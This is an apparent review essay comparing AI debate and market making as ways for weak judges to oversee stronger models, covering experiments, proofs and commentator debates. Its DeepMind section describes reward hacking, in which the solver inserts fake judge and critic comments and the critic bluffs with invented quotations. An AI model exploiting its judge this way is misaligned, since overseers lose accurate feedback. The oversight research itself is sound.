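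Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The judges' probabilities were also better calibrated after human debates, differing from their actual success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.17 after consultancies. Judges who were at least 95% sure were still overconfident, as they were right 88% of the time.

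Those confident errors lowered scores. After human debates, the judges' average score was −0.89, only slightly better than the −1 for answering 0.50 at the start and stopping. Without the length penalty, it would have been about −0.8. Someone who saw only the verdicts and gave each one a probability of 0.84, the judges' overall accuracy, would have scored −0.63. By this measure, the judges' own probabilities were worse than their verdicts combined with their track record, whereas the well-calibrated judge in the previous section always gains by reporting a probability.

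In their 2024 study of weak judges, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to answer 1 or 2 and counted how often it was right across nine tasks. They had no access to output probabilities for Gemini Pro 1.5, their main debater and one of the judges. Their mixed results for debate therefore concern only which answer the judge chose.

### Training on the judge's confidence

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the judge's probability as the training reward. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked to state a probability, so they first trained it further on 1,611 debates and consultancies labeled with human judges' verdicts and confidence. They then used the probabilities the model assigned to the two debaters' names rather than the number it wrote, because the former were better calibrated.

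The debaters were copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B. They learned through direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favor the better one. To make the pairs, a debater wrote two versions of a speech and the debate continued separately from each. Standard DPO needs to know only which version did better. Arnesen and colleagues objected that this meant "throwing away information about the exact reward", so they set a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

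target = σ(γC₀ − γC₁)

Here C₀ and C₁ are the judge's expected final confidence in the debater's side after each speech, and γ is a constant, set to 7 for debate. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If C₀ is 0.60 and C₁ is 0.55, the target is 0.59. If C₀ is 0.95 and C₁ is 0.55, the target is 0.94. Standard DPO would treat the first speech as certainly better in both cases.

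They also tried replacing C with its logarithm, log C, or with its log-odds, log(C/(1 − C)). The log-odds version gives more weight to changes near certainty, so moving the judge from 0.90 to 0.988 counts as much as moving it from 0.50 to 0.90. (The paper's example equates a move from 0.10 to 0.90 with one from 0.90 to 0.99, which doesn't follow from its formula.) After one round of training, the log-odds version won 71% of its debates against a model trained with standard DPO, and the log version won 67%. Against the version that used the probability itself, the log-odds version won 42% and the log version won 41%.

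A graded reward thus produced more persuasive debaters than a binary one. The experiment may understate the difference, because even the binary version used the judge's probability to decide which speech was better. If the debaters had learned only from verdicts, speeches that left the judge at 0.60 and 0.95 would both have counted as wins, and the debaters would have learned nothing from comparing them. But this comparison measured win rates, and a debater who persuades the judge more often doesn't necessarily inform it better.

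In Arnesen and colleagues' study, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the full course of training with the probability reward, although the training never used the correct answers. The debaters learned to quote 96% more words from the story. Consultants trained in the same way quoted 70% fewer, and their training did not make the judge more accurate.

The judge's confidence also helped to combine separate reports. A judge who heard one consultant was right 68% of the time. Averaging the judge's probabilities from two consultancies, one for each answer, raised this to 72%. Verdicts alone would have tied whenever the judge believed both consultants. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, and to 77% with debate. Rebuttals seem to have added little, because debates with only opening speeches were as accurate as debates with two rounds.

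### Training on repeated verdicts

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training debaters on a graded reward without asking the judge for a probability. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both debaters. As Alice, it solved competition-style mathematics problems, and as Bob, it criticized Alice's solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and judged whether Alice's answer was correct after reading both sides. It judged each exchange eight times independently, and Alice's reward was her share of the votes. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

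They used correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trained directly on them. The judge alone solved about 67% of the held-out problems. Alice began slightly below that and soon passed it.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

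Debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers, an absolute gain of only 2.1 points. The debate figure pools runs with different limits on the critic's length and one run with a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

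They considered it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Without one, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is called reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Alice began inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's decisions tracked correctness for much longer. Alice's reward was an average of eight votes in both cases, so a graded reward did not prevent the hacking by itself.

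The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized Bob for exceeding them. At 150 words, Bob used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy held up. The limits leave less room to explain a subtle error, so they may keep some partial evidence from the judge.

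Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble over a problem's wording, such as whether its numbers were real or complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes, though they sometimes won a few. A reward based on the majority verdict would have ignored those few votes, but Bob's reward was based on the average, so each one increased it. A reward that includes the judge's partial doubts therefore also includes unjustified ones.

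Another experiment weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words. Hacking then happened faster, and Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply to the critique, accuracy rose to nearly what the standard judge had achieved with a single critique.

The study did not test how many votes are needed. Its main experiments all used eight votes, and one side experiment used seven only to match the number of judgments in a different method. The study shows that debate training can work with averaged verdicts, but not how much the averaging contributed.

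### What an average of verdicts recovers

Suppose the judge would vote for Alice 75% of the time if it read the same debate many times. A single vote is either 1 or 0, so it has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.43. Averaging eight independent votes divides this by √8, which gives 0.15. The average is still a rough estimate, since Alice would get half the votes or fewer about 11% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 75 votes.

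Averaging doesn't change the expected reward. With one vote per debate, Alice would still earn 0.75 on average, so a training method that follows the average reward should learn the same thing from single verdicts, though more slowly. This weakens the argument that win-lose rewards discard partial evidence. If the judge's verdict varies from one reading to the next, the chance of winning can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the debaters in the 2018 proposal try to maximize that chance.

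Repeated verdicts are particularly useful when the judge reasons in writing, because its output probability can be close to 1 for whatever verdict it prints. If the judge reasons through the debate again for each vote, it may reach a different conclusion, which shows doubt that the output probability doesn't reflect.

But the share of votes can differ from the judge's probability. The two match if the judge votes for each side with the probability it assigns to that side. A judge that always picks the more likely side votes the same way at 0.55 and at 0.95, so collecting more votes doesn't reveal which probability it holds.

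Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. A judge might reach a slightly different belief on each reading, then vote for the side it thinks is more likely to be right. The table shows how often such a judge would vote for Alice if the log-odds of its belief followed a bell curve around a typical value.

| Typical probability that Alice is right | Judge votes in proportion to belief | Picks likelier side, belief varies widely (SD 1) | Picks likelier side, belief varies little (SD 0.1) | Picks likelier side, belief never varies |
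|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

A vote share near 98% could come from a consistent judge that barely favors Alice or from an erratic one that strongly favors her. A developer could use problems with known answers to measure how often Alice is right when she gets, for example, six votes out of eight. That would let the developer convert an erratic judge's vote shares into probabilities, but it can't help with a judge whose votes are always unanimous.

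An experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that this limit may matter in practice. They rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether or not it favored Alice, and Bob improved only slowly. They propose that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its first assessment. More votes would reduce the noise, but they would not help if the judge kept giving the same verdict.

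### When weighted votes match a market

Irving and colleagues also suggested replacing one judge with a majority vote of several. Different judges may notice different evidence, so their votes can carry more information than one judge's uncertainty. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023) proved in *Condorcet Markets* that, under certain assumptions, a suitably weighted majority vote picks the same answer as a prediction market.

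The model has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Each person gets a private clue that points to the right answer with probability q, which the person knows and which is above 0.5. The clues are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. In an election, everyone votes for the answer their clue supports. In the market, they buy shares in either answer. Everyone starts with the same amount of money and ignores the effect of their own trades on the price, which settles where supply equals demand.

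The voting rule that matches the market depends on how people bet. If they maximize their expected winnings, each stakes everything on whichever answer looks underpriced, and the higher-priced answer is the one a simple majority would choose. Kelly bettors, who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, stake more when their belief is further from the price. The price then equals their average belief, and the higher-priced answer is the one that would win a vote in which each person has weight 2q − 1, where q is the probability they give the answer they vote for.

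The most accurate weighting is log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds that a person's clue is right. To match it, Airiau and colleagues tax the Kelly bettors' winnings. As the tax gets more severe, everyone stakes less, but better-informed people account for a larger share of the total staked. In the limit, the price favors the same answer as the log-odds vote.

In one of their examples, five people have clues that are right with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The first and last clues point to answer A and the other three to B. The final column below gives each rule's accuracy over all combinations of clues the five people could receive.

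| How people bet | Matching vote weights | Choice in the example | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected winnings | Equal | B (price of A is 0.40) | 81.6% |
| Kelly betting | 2q − 1 | A (price of A is 0.52) | 89.8% |
| Kelly betting with the limiting tax | log(q/(1 − q)) | A | 90.0% |

The first market does no better than a simple majority, so having a price does not guarantee that the evidence is used well. With the best weights, the first person outweighs the other four combined, so the group is right exactly as often as that person.

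The theorem concerns only which answer comes out ahead. In the example, the Kelly price of A is 0.52, but combining the five clues correctly gives A a probability of 0.72. The price favors the right side but would mislead someone who needed to know how confident to be.

The assumptions also mean that the theorem does not apply directly to the DeepMind experiment. One model's eight votes on one transcript all rest on the same evidence, so they are not independent clues. The theorem's market also pays out according to the true answer, whereas market making pays out according to the judge's final belief. Airiau and colleagues list further restrictions, including that everyone has the same attitude to risk and that the market runs only once.

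The weights carry much of the information. In this model, q is both a person's accuracy and their confidence in the answer they vote for, so a weighted vote records how strong the evidence is as well as which way it points. Weights based on a judge's overall record would not show how strong the evidence is on a particular question. The three judges whose verdicts the previous section combined are each right 77.5% of the time, so they would get equal weights and the result would be a simple majority. To do better, the developer would have to ask each judge how confident it is on the question at hand. In a market, the size of each trader's stake can show this confidence, and the operator doesn't need to know how accurate anyone is.

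## The case that comparing arguments reveals more than a price

A judge has to understand the evidence well enough to weigh it before putting a good probability on a claim, but can pick the winner of a debate just by seeing which of two arguments is better. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter and later co-authored Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study of weak judges, pointed this out in the comments on Hubinger's post about market making. He argued that debate could settle much harder questions than a market could with the same number of arguments. If he is right, a market's price might accurately reflect a judge's uncertainty about a question that a debate would have answered.

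### Adding a list two numbers at a time

In Shah's example, the judge has to find the sum of a long list but can add only two numbers at a time. Suppose the list is 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 7 and 4, which adds up to 39, and a dishonest debater claims the total is 43. Asked for the totals of the two halves, the liar answers 17 and 26. The judge can confirm that 17 and 26 make 43. The honest debater knows that the first half adds up to 17, so it challenges the 26. The liar splits 26 into 11 and 15. The honest debater challenges the 15, and the liar splits it into 7 and 8. The judge can see that the last number on the list is 4, not 8, so the liar loses.

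Each split halved the disputed part of the list, so eight numbers took three splits. The number of splits grows with log₂ N, so a list of 1,024 numbers takes 10 and a list of a million takes 20. The judge never adds up the list, and accepts the 17 without checking it because an opponent who wanted to win would have challenged a wrong figure.

In simple market making, a trader could also tell the judge that the first half adds up to 17, but the judge would have no reason to believe it. The trader has to show each addition, which takes 7 additions for eight numbers and 1,023 for 1,024. If the arguments run out before the trader finishes, the judge has to guess the total, and the market maker learns to predict that guess.

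Shah described the difference using two classes of problems from computer science. He compared market making to NP, the class of problems whose solutions, such as a completed sudoku, a computer can check quickly. He compared debate to PSPACE, the larger class in Irving and colleagues' proof. It includes questions such as whether the first player in a board game can force a win within a set number of moves. No short list of moves would prove that, because the player needs an answer to every possible reply, but two expert players can still test the claim by playing the game.

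On this analogy, a debate of t statements should lead to the answer the judge would reach by exploring a whole tree of arguments that grows exponentially with t. A market maker would at best predict what the judge thinks after hearing the t most relevant arguments. Shah concluded that market making would either give worse answers than debate with transcripts of the same length, or take more resources to train with longer transcripts.

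When a question has many possible answers, debaters defend only two of them, while a trader can argue for any. Hubinger thought this probably made the market's final answer better than debate's, but he didn't believe it very strongly.

### Citing the market maker's own answers

Hubinger replied that market making could solve the list example in a single step if traders could cite the market maker's answers to other questions. The trader would ask the market maker for the total of each half, get 17 and 22, and tell the judge that the whole list adds up to 39.

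For this to work, the judge must listen to only two kinds of argument:

1. The total of a list with one number is that number.
2. The total of a longer list is the sum of the market maker's most likely answers for its two halves.

Hubinger then proved that an unexploitable market maker, one whose answer no acceptable argument could change, always gives the right total. For a list of one number, a trader could correct any wrong answer by pointing at the number, so the market maker must be right. Now suppose it is right about every list shorter than n. It then gives the right totals for both halves of a list of n numbers, and the judge can add those two totals. A trader could therefore correct a wrong total for the full list, so the market maker must already give the right one. Repeating this step extends the result from lists of one number to lists of any length.

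Hubinger came to think that the argument generalizes to every problem that a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory. His follow-up post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, ranks oversight proposals by the problems they could solve with an efficient judge and perfectly trained models. Market making ranks above basic debate but below debate with cross-examination, in which debaters can question each other's earlier selves. The ranking gives only lower bounds, so a proposal could be stronger than its place suggests, and Hubinger later marked the list as out of date. The post notes that debate needs optimal play to reach its place. If the judge must be able to verify the answer, debate can handle only a smaller class of problems.

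### When the market maker's answers are wrong

The judge in Hubinger's proof relies on answers it can't check. Shah worried that this would break training, because a trader could cite a wrong answer and the judge would give feedback as if it were right. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate experiments at OpenAI, asked what happens when the market maker is only mostly right. If it gets each half of the list right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the judge's sum is right about 81% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, training would penalize the market maker for giving the correct total. Hubinger answered that his guarantee applies in the limit of infinite training data.

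Wrong answers can also support each other. In Shah's example, a trader defends "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market maker's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, then defends that answer by citing the market maker's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. The proof avoids such circles because each total depends only on totals of shorter lists, down to single numbers that the judge can see. Hubinger thought a judge could in principle insist on this structure for any claim a computer can settle. Shah replied that real judges wouldn't manage it, and compared the idea to saying a person could in principle write down a reward that captures everything they want. Hubinger also suggested spending part of the training on the smaller questions.

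Another commenter suggested that correct answers would spread from simpler questions to harder ones during training. A judge who knows that a half-trained market maker is more reliable on short lists would find an argument from short lists more convincing than a roundabout one. The commenter conceded that this is much less natural outside computation, where it may be unclear which questions are simpler. For instance, a trader might argue that a bridge design is safe because a competent engineer would approve it, and that the engineer would approve it because it is safe, though neither question is simpler than the other.

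Abram Demski asked whether debaters could use circular arguments too. Shah thought debate was better protected, because the transcript shows a whole chain of reasons and an opponent can point out that it loops. This protection fails if the loop is longer than the debate. Barnes proposed having debaters give up points to have a claim examined further. An honest debater would do so when its claim rests on something the judge can eventually check. A debater with a circular argument would keep giving up points without reaching anything the judge could check, and if it refused to give them up, the judge would ignore the disputed claim. Demski thought this might address much of his concern about debate.

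### Questions that outlast the arguments

Shah was also the commenter who proposed the coin game, which shows what a price can miss when time is short. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins landed heads, and the trader can make only 10 arguments, each revealing one coin. The judge's estimate starts at 500 heads and moves by half a head per coin, so it ends between 495 and 505 whichever coins the trader reveals. If the trader picks coins at random, the final estimate averages 501, and a market maker that answers 501 has correctly predicted that average. In a debate, halving the disputed set of coins 10 times would narrow a disagreement over the total to a single coin.

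More time wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the trader can gain by releasing evidence slowly and unpredictably. Hubinger wanted to rule this out with a properly myopic trader, one that ignores the future, but Shah guessed that the training would still not converge on the truth, even with unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity. In a debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, and Shah thought it possible to prove that training debaters against each other reaches an equilibrium. The trader's training isn't a game in that sense, because the trader's arguments change what it will face next, but it ignores those effects.

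He also doubted that the judge would stick to Hubinger's two kinds of argument. Suppose a list of 100 numbers adds up to about 1,000. A trader could claim that it picked two numbers at random, 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500, when it had actually picked two of the largest. If this sways the judge at all, the trader has a reason to say it. Hubinger replied that the trader gains nothing in the long run if a later argument changes the judge's mind back. Shah pointed out that the later argument has to fit into the transcript. Hubinger then suggested that a trader could cite the market maker's prediction that the judge should not be convinced. Shah agreed that market making could in principle solve any computable problem if the judge trusts such citations and the training doesn't break. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether the training would break, and both wanted experiments.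 Holmes and Gho and colleagues didn't train their models, so their work can't settle that question.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked about questions that would take people far longer to settle than anything in the training data. He imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. After a fixed number of arguments, the person's answer might depend mostly on their background and temperament, and the market maker would predict that answer. Hubinger said he would stop training on a question only when the judge's belief had settled. He couldn't say what a model trained this way would do with a question that takes longer. Debate has the same problem by default, although a debater can argue that the question can't be decided in the time available.

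### Paying for information that survives scrutiny

Hubinger's scheme was designed for predicting a judge's answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend it to any decision in which information could help someone choose better. They begin with a problem in paying for information by its immediate value. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows a fact that raises the buyer's probability to 40%, and some context that brings it back down to 20%. The buyer pays for the improvement she expects in her log score. The fact alone is worth 0.31 to her, while the fact with its context is worth 0.04, so the seller leaves the context out. (Their own figures are the gains if the event happens, which give the same ranking.)

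In their solution, which they call the marginal value mechanism, copies of a model take turns adding information:

1. After each contribution, the evaluator records what they would now decide.
2. The process ends when the next copy expects to earn nothing by adding more.
3. Using everything they have heard, the evaluator estimates how much each contribution improved the decision.
4. Each copy receives that amount, minus the cost of its information.

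If one copy states only the misleading fact and another adds the context, the evaluator ends at 20% and uses that final belief to score both changes. Moving the probability from 10% to 40% now counts as a loss of 0.05, and moving it from 40% to 20% as a gain of 0.09. The first copy would have earned 0.04 if it had included the context. For a yes-or-no forecast, these rewards match the expected profits of traders in an LMSR market with b = 1, calculated from the evaluator's final belief. Hubinger's trader, by contrast, can earn a reward for moving the forecast away from that belief.

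Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy makes a statement that nobody can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. Among all such statements, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to the evaluator. Whether anyone can profitably add to a statement depends on the possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on, much as an opening claim in debate depends on what the opponent could say. This gives the market some of debate's structure.

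It can still suppress the truth when the truth is expensive to defend. In one of their examples, a cheap fact correctly shows that option 1 is better than option 0, a second cheap fact seems to refute it, and a third refutes the second but costs 100 to provide. Nobody reveals the first fact, because someone would refute it cheaply and nobody would pay to defend it. The two researchers hope to prove that the evaluator's loss can't exceed the cost of such a defense. A debater with too few words left to answer a misleading objection would be in a similar position.

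### Designing the rule that picks the winner

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, show how a contest can reveal something that the arguments don't contain. A politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of the 40 cases on record, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists who know all the cases each submit four that support their own position. Since both can do this, the politician learns nothing from seeing four cases on each side.

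But the economist with 32 cases has 35,960 ways to choose four, and the other has only 70. The politician can exploit this by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have four that fit.

One rule in the paper randomly marks about 0.45% of all possible submissions as preferred. A preferred submission beats any that isn't preferred, and a random draw made in advance decides between each pair of preferred ones. The economist with more evidence will have about 162 preferred submissions to choose from, while the other will usually have none. If both economists know the rule and each other's options, the politician can pick the right side at least 99.99% of the time. If they don't know each other's options, the politician can rank all submissions at random and let the higher-ranked one win, which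 picks the wrong side in about 0.2% of cases.

These results strongly support the idea that a judge can learn from a contest without being able to weigh its arguments. But the improvement comes from the contest's rules, and a politician who understood them could state a probability afterward just as well as name a winner. The rule also requires the politician to know which arguments each side would have in every possible situation and how likely each situation is. Even with all this information, deciding whether any rule would always pick the right side is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

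Heckett and Conitzer also prove that a rule that sometimes picks the winner at random can make fewer errors than any rule that never does. In 90% of cases in their example, each side has a single argument, and an ordering like that of rock, paper, scissors always picks the right winner. A fourth argument is available to the wrong side in another 6% of cases and to the right side in the remaining 4%. Tossing a coin whenever someone uses that argument gives an error rate of 5.0%, while any rule without chance has an error rate of at least 5.6%. The debaters in this model care only about winning, so a graded verdict can improve a debate even when nobody reads it as a degree of belief.

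### A test with weaker judges

In experiments from May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps a weaker model, the judge, assess answers that the judge can see in full. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second, the critic, decided whether to agree. The judge then labeled the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the same proposer defended the same solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

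The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect." Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses a label with the share of cases deserving that label that it finds. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct uses of the label, FP wrong uses, and FN cases the judge missed. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is 80% accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect," so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

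The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
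| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the more reliable one. Extra text alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When a second consultant wrote and defended its own solution, performance on the same pairing rose by only 2.1 points, which could be chance.

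Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion without checking it. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effects of the critic's advantage, the judge's checking, and the models' general ability. But when the 122B model replaced the 35B judge in the first pairing, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while after debate it rose only from 83.3 to 83.7. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

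This supports Shah's position less than it first appears to. A judge who couldn't solve a problem became better at recognizing wrong solutions, but where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge seems to have adopted the critic's existing judgments, whereas Shah argues that a contest can settle questions the judge couldn't settle by checking one side's case.

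Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, as in Arnesen and colleagues' earlier study. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. If debate helped by narrowing a disagreement step by step, the later rounds in these experiments should have made a difference.

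The theory could still be right about harder problems. A single failing input proves a program wrong, so many of these disputes didn't need to be narrowed. The debaters also spoke simultaneously for just two rounds, without a procedure for picking one disputed claim and breaking it down. Testing the theory would require problems with no short refutation and debaters who can find the right claim to challenge. Rebuttals may also matter more in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't study. In DeepMind's training experiment, letting the solver answer its critic recovered most of the accuracy lost by weakening the judge.

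Theories that depend on many rounds have little support so far from experiments with language models. The benefit that Elasky and colleagues measured came from one good criticism, which a trader in market making could also supply.

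## The 2025 experiment that reported higher accuracy for market making

In November 2025, Gho and colleagues reported that market making answered more questions correctly than debate. Their paper covers market making in some detail, with 80 results from 16 models, but it doesn't describe the debates and gives almost no figures for them. The 80 results compare market making only with the same model's first answer.

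### A model arguing with its copy

Each run used two copies of one language model. One copy, the market maker, read a yes-or-no question and wrote a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The other, the trader, read this judgment and wrote one sentence supporting or refuting it. Its instructions were to move the probability as far as possible "without making up information". The market maker then gave a new judgment that took into account the trader's arguments so far.

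In the sample prompt, the question is whether someone was morally wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The market maker gives a probability of 0.0, which means certainty that the action was acceptable. Since that probability can't go any lower, the trader can change it only by arguing that the action was wrong.

The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues then counted how often the first and final judgments were correct.

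This design omits much of the proposal in *AI safety via market making*. The models were not trained or rewarded, and there was no judge whose opinion the market maker could forecast, so it gave its own. The two copies were also equally capable, so the experiment can't show whether a weak judge could use market making to supervise a stronger model. It still went further than Holmes's toy version, which showed that freely available models could play both roles but did not measure whether their answers improved.

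The lack of training also changes what an improvement between the first price and the last means. A trained market maker's opening price should already reflect the arguments to come, so a large improvement would suggest that its training was incomplete. In an untrained model, the same improvement shows that the model answers better after the exchange than before it. Testing Hubinger's proposal would require training a market maker and measuring the accuracy of its opening price.

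### Gains over the first answer

Each question in the five test sets had two answer choices. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge, and Scruples and the two ETHICS sets test moral judgment. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice | Results below the first answer |
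|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 11 of 25 |
| Qwen (7 models) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 2 of 35 |
| Llama (4 models) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 9 of 20 |

The paper reports an average of −1.0 for the GPT models on ETHICS justice, but this leaves out GPT-4.1 nano. The average across all five models is −0.3.

Changes in accuracy ranged from a 3.5-point loss for Llama 8B on ETHICS commonsense to a 20.1-point gain for Qwen 14B on ETHICS justice. Market making lowered accuracy in 22 of the 80 results, including 20 of the 45 for GPT and Llama models. The median gain was 6.2 points for Qwen and 0.5 for GPT and Llama combined. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, accounted for 29.3 of the 31.9 points that the GPT family gained across its 25 results. Llama's average gain of 5.0 points on TruthfulQA came mostly from a 17.0-point gain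 by the 70B model.

Some of the small changes could be chance. The paper gives no error margins, but its TruthfulQA gains all correspond to whole or half numbers of questions out of 790. If a tenth of the answers changed between the first judgment and the last, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gain or loss of up to about two points. Five of the 16 TruthfulQA results are that small. The largest Qwen gains are far outside this range.

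Gho and colleagues describe the gains as an inverted U, with mid-sized models benefiting most because they can follow an argument but their answers are still uncertain enough to change. The Qwen results roughly fit this pattern. Averaged over the five test sets, the gain rises from zero for the 0.6B model to 14.0 points for the 8B model, falls to 4.0 for the 32B model, then rises to 6.5 for the 235B model. The Llama results don't fit, since the largest model gained most and the 8B model's accuracy fell slightly.

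Simple arithmetic could explain part of the decline among larger models. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that the exchange corrects, and v the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

gain = (1 − a)r − av

Suppose two models respond to arguments in the same way, so that the exchange corrects 40% of each model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 10 points, while one that starts at 80% gains nothing because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. The paper reports neither rate, and its table omits the starting accuracies, so a reader can't tell how much of the pattern comes from differences in starting accuracy.

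### When the price counts as settled

Gho and colleagues call their stopping rule mathematically grounded and count this as an advantage over debate's "arbitrary round limits". But they chose the 0.2 threshold and the ten-judgment limit themselves, and report no results for other values. A debate could use the same rule if the judge stated a probability after each turn.

The rule can also stop an exchange while the price is still moving. Prices of 0.36, 0.45 and 0.54 lie within 0.2 of each other, so the exchange would end even though the price is rising steadily and the answer has just changed from "no" to "yes." An exchange also ends after the first two arguments if they have little effect. The paper doesn't report how many exchanges ended under this rule and how many reached the limit.

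At the other extreme, a market maker could side with the latest argument every time. Its price might swing between 0.1 and 0.9 with every argument, so it would never meet the threshold. Its tenth judgment would follow nine arguments, an odd number, so it would always be the opposite of its first. A model that started at 70% accuracy would finish at 30%. With a limit of nine judgments, it would finish at 70%.

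Some language models usually abandon a correct answer after reading a one-sentence argument for a wrong one. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had models write such arguments for multiple-choice exam questions. They then showed each argument to a fresh copy of the same model that had just answered the question correctly. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned its correct answer 97% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 77%, GPT-5.1 25% and Qwen3.5-35B 19%. The prompt applied no social pressure, such as an objection from a user. Longer arguments made little difference. On average, models abandoned 48% of correct answers after one sentence and 50% after ten.

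These rates don't carry over directly to market making. Nikeghbal and colleagues always asked for an argument on the wrong side, while the trader could take either side and had instructions not to invent anything. But a trader whose goal is to move the price as far as possible will usually argue against a confident estimate, even when it is correct. The size of the movement then depends on how easy the market maker is to persuade as well as on the strength of the evidence. A price may also stay still because the market maker is hard to persuade or because the trader argued badly.

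A stable price means more in Hubinger's scheme than in this experiment, because a well-trained trader would have used any argument that could still move it. An untrained trader writing a single sentence may miss such an argument. In the sample prompt, it can't see its own earlier arguments, so it might repeat one.

### What extra answers can do without a trader

The market maker could answer up to ten times and the trader up to nine, while the baseline was a single answer. Accuracy might also have risen without a trader if the extra computation had gone to asking the model the same question several times and taking a vote, or to asking it to reconsider.

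Voting helps when a model is unreliable but usually right. If it answers a question correctly on 60% of independent attempts, the majority of nine attempts will be correct 73% of the time, but if it is right on only 40% of attempts, the majority will be correct 27% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy on a test where the model is more likely to be right than wrong on most questions, even though it adds no new arguments.

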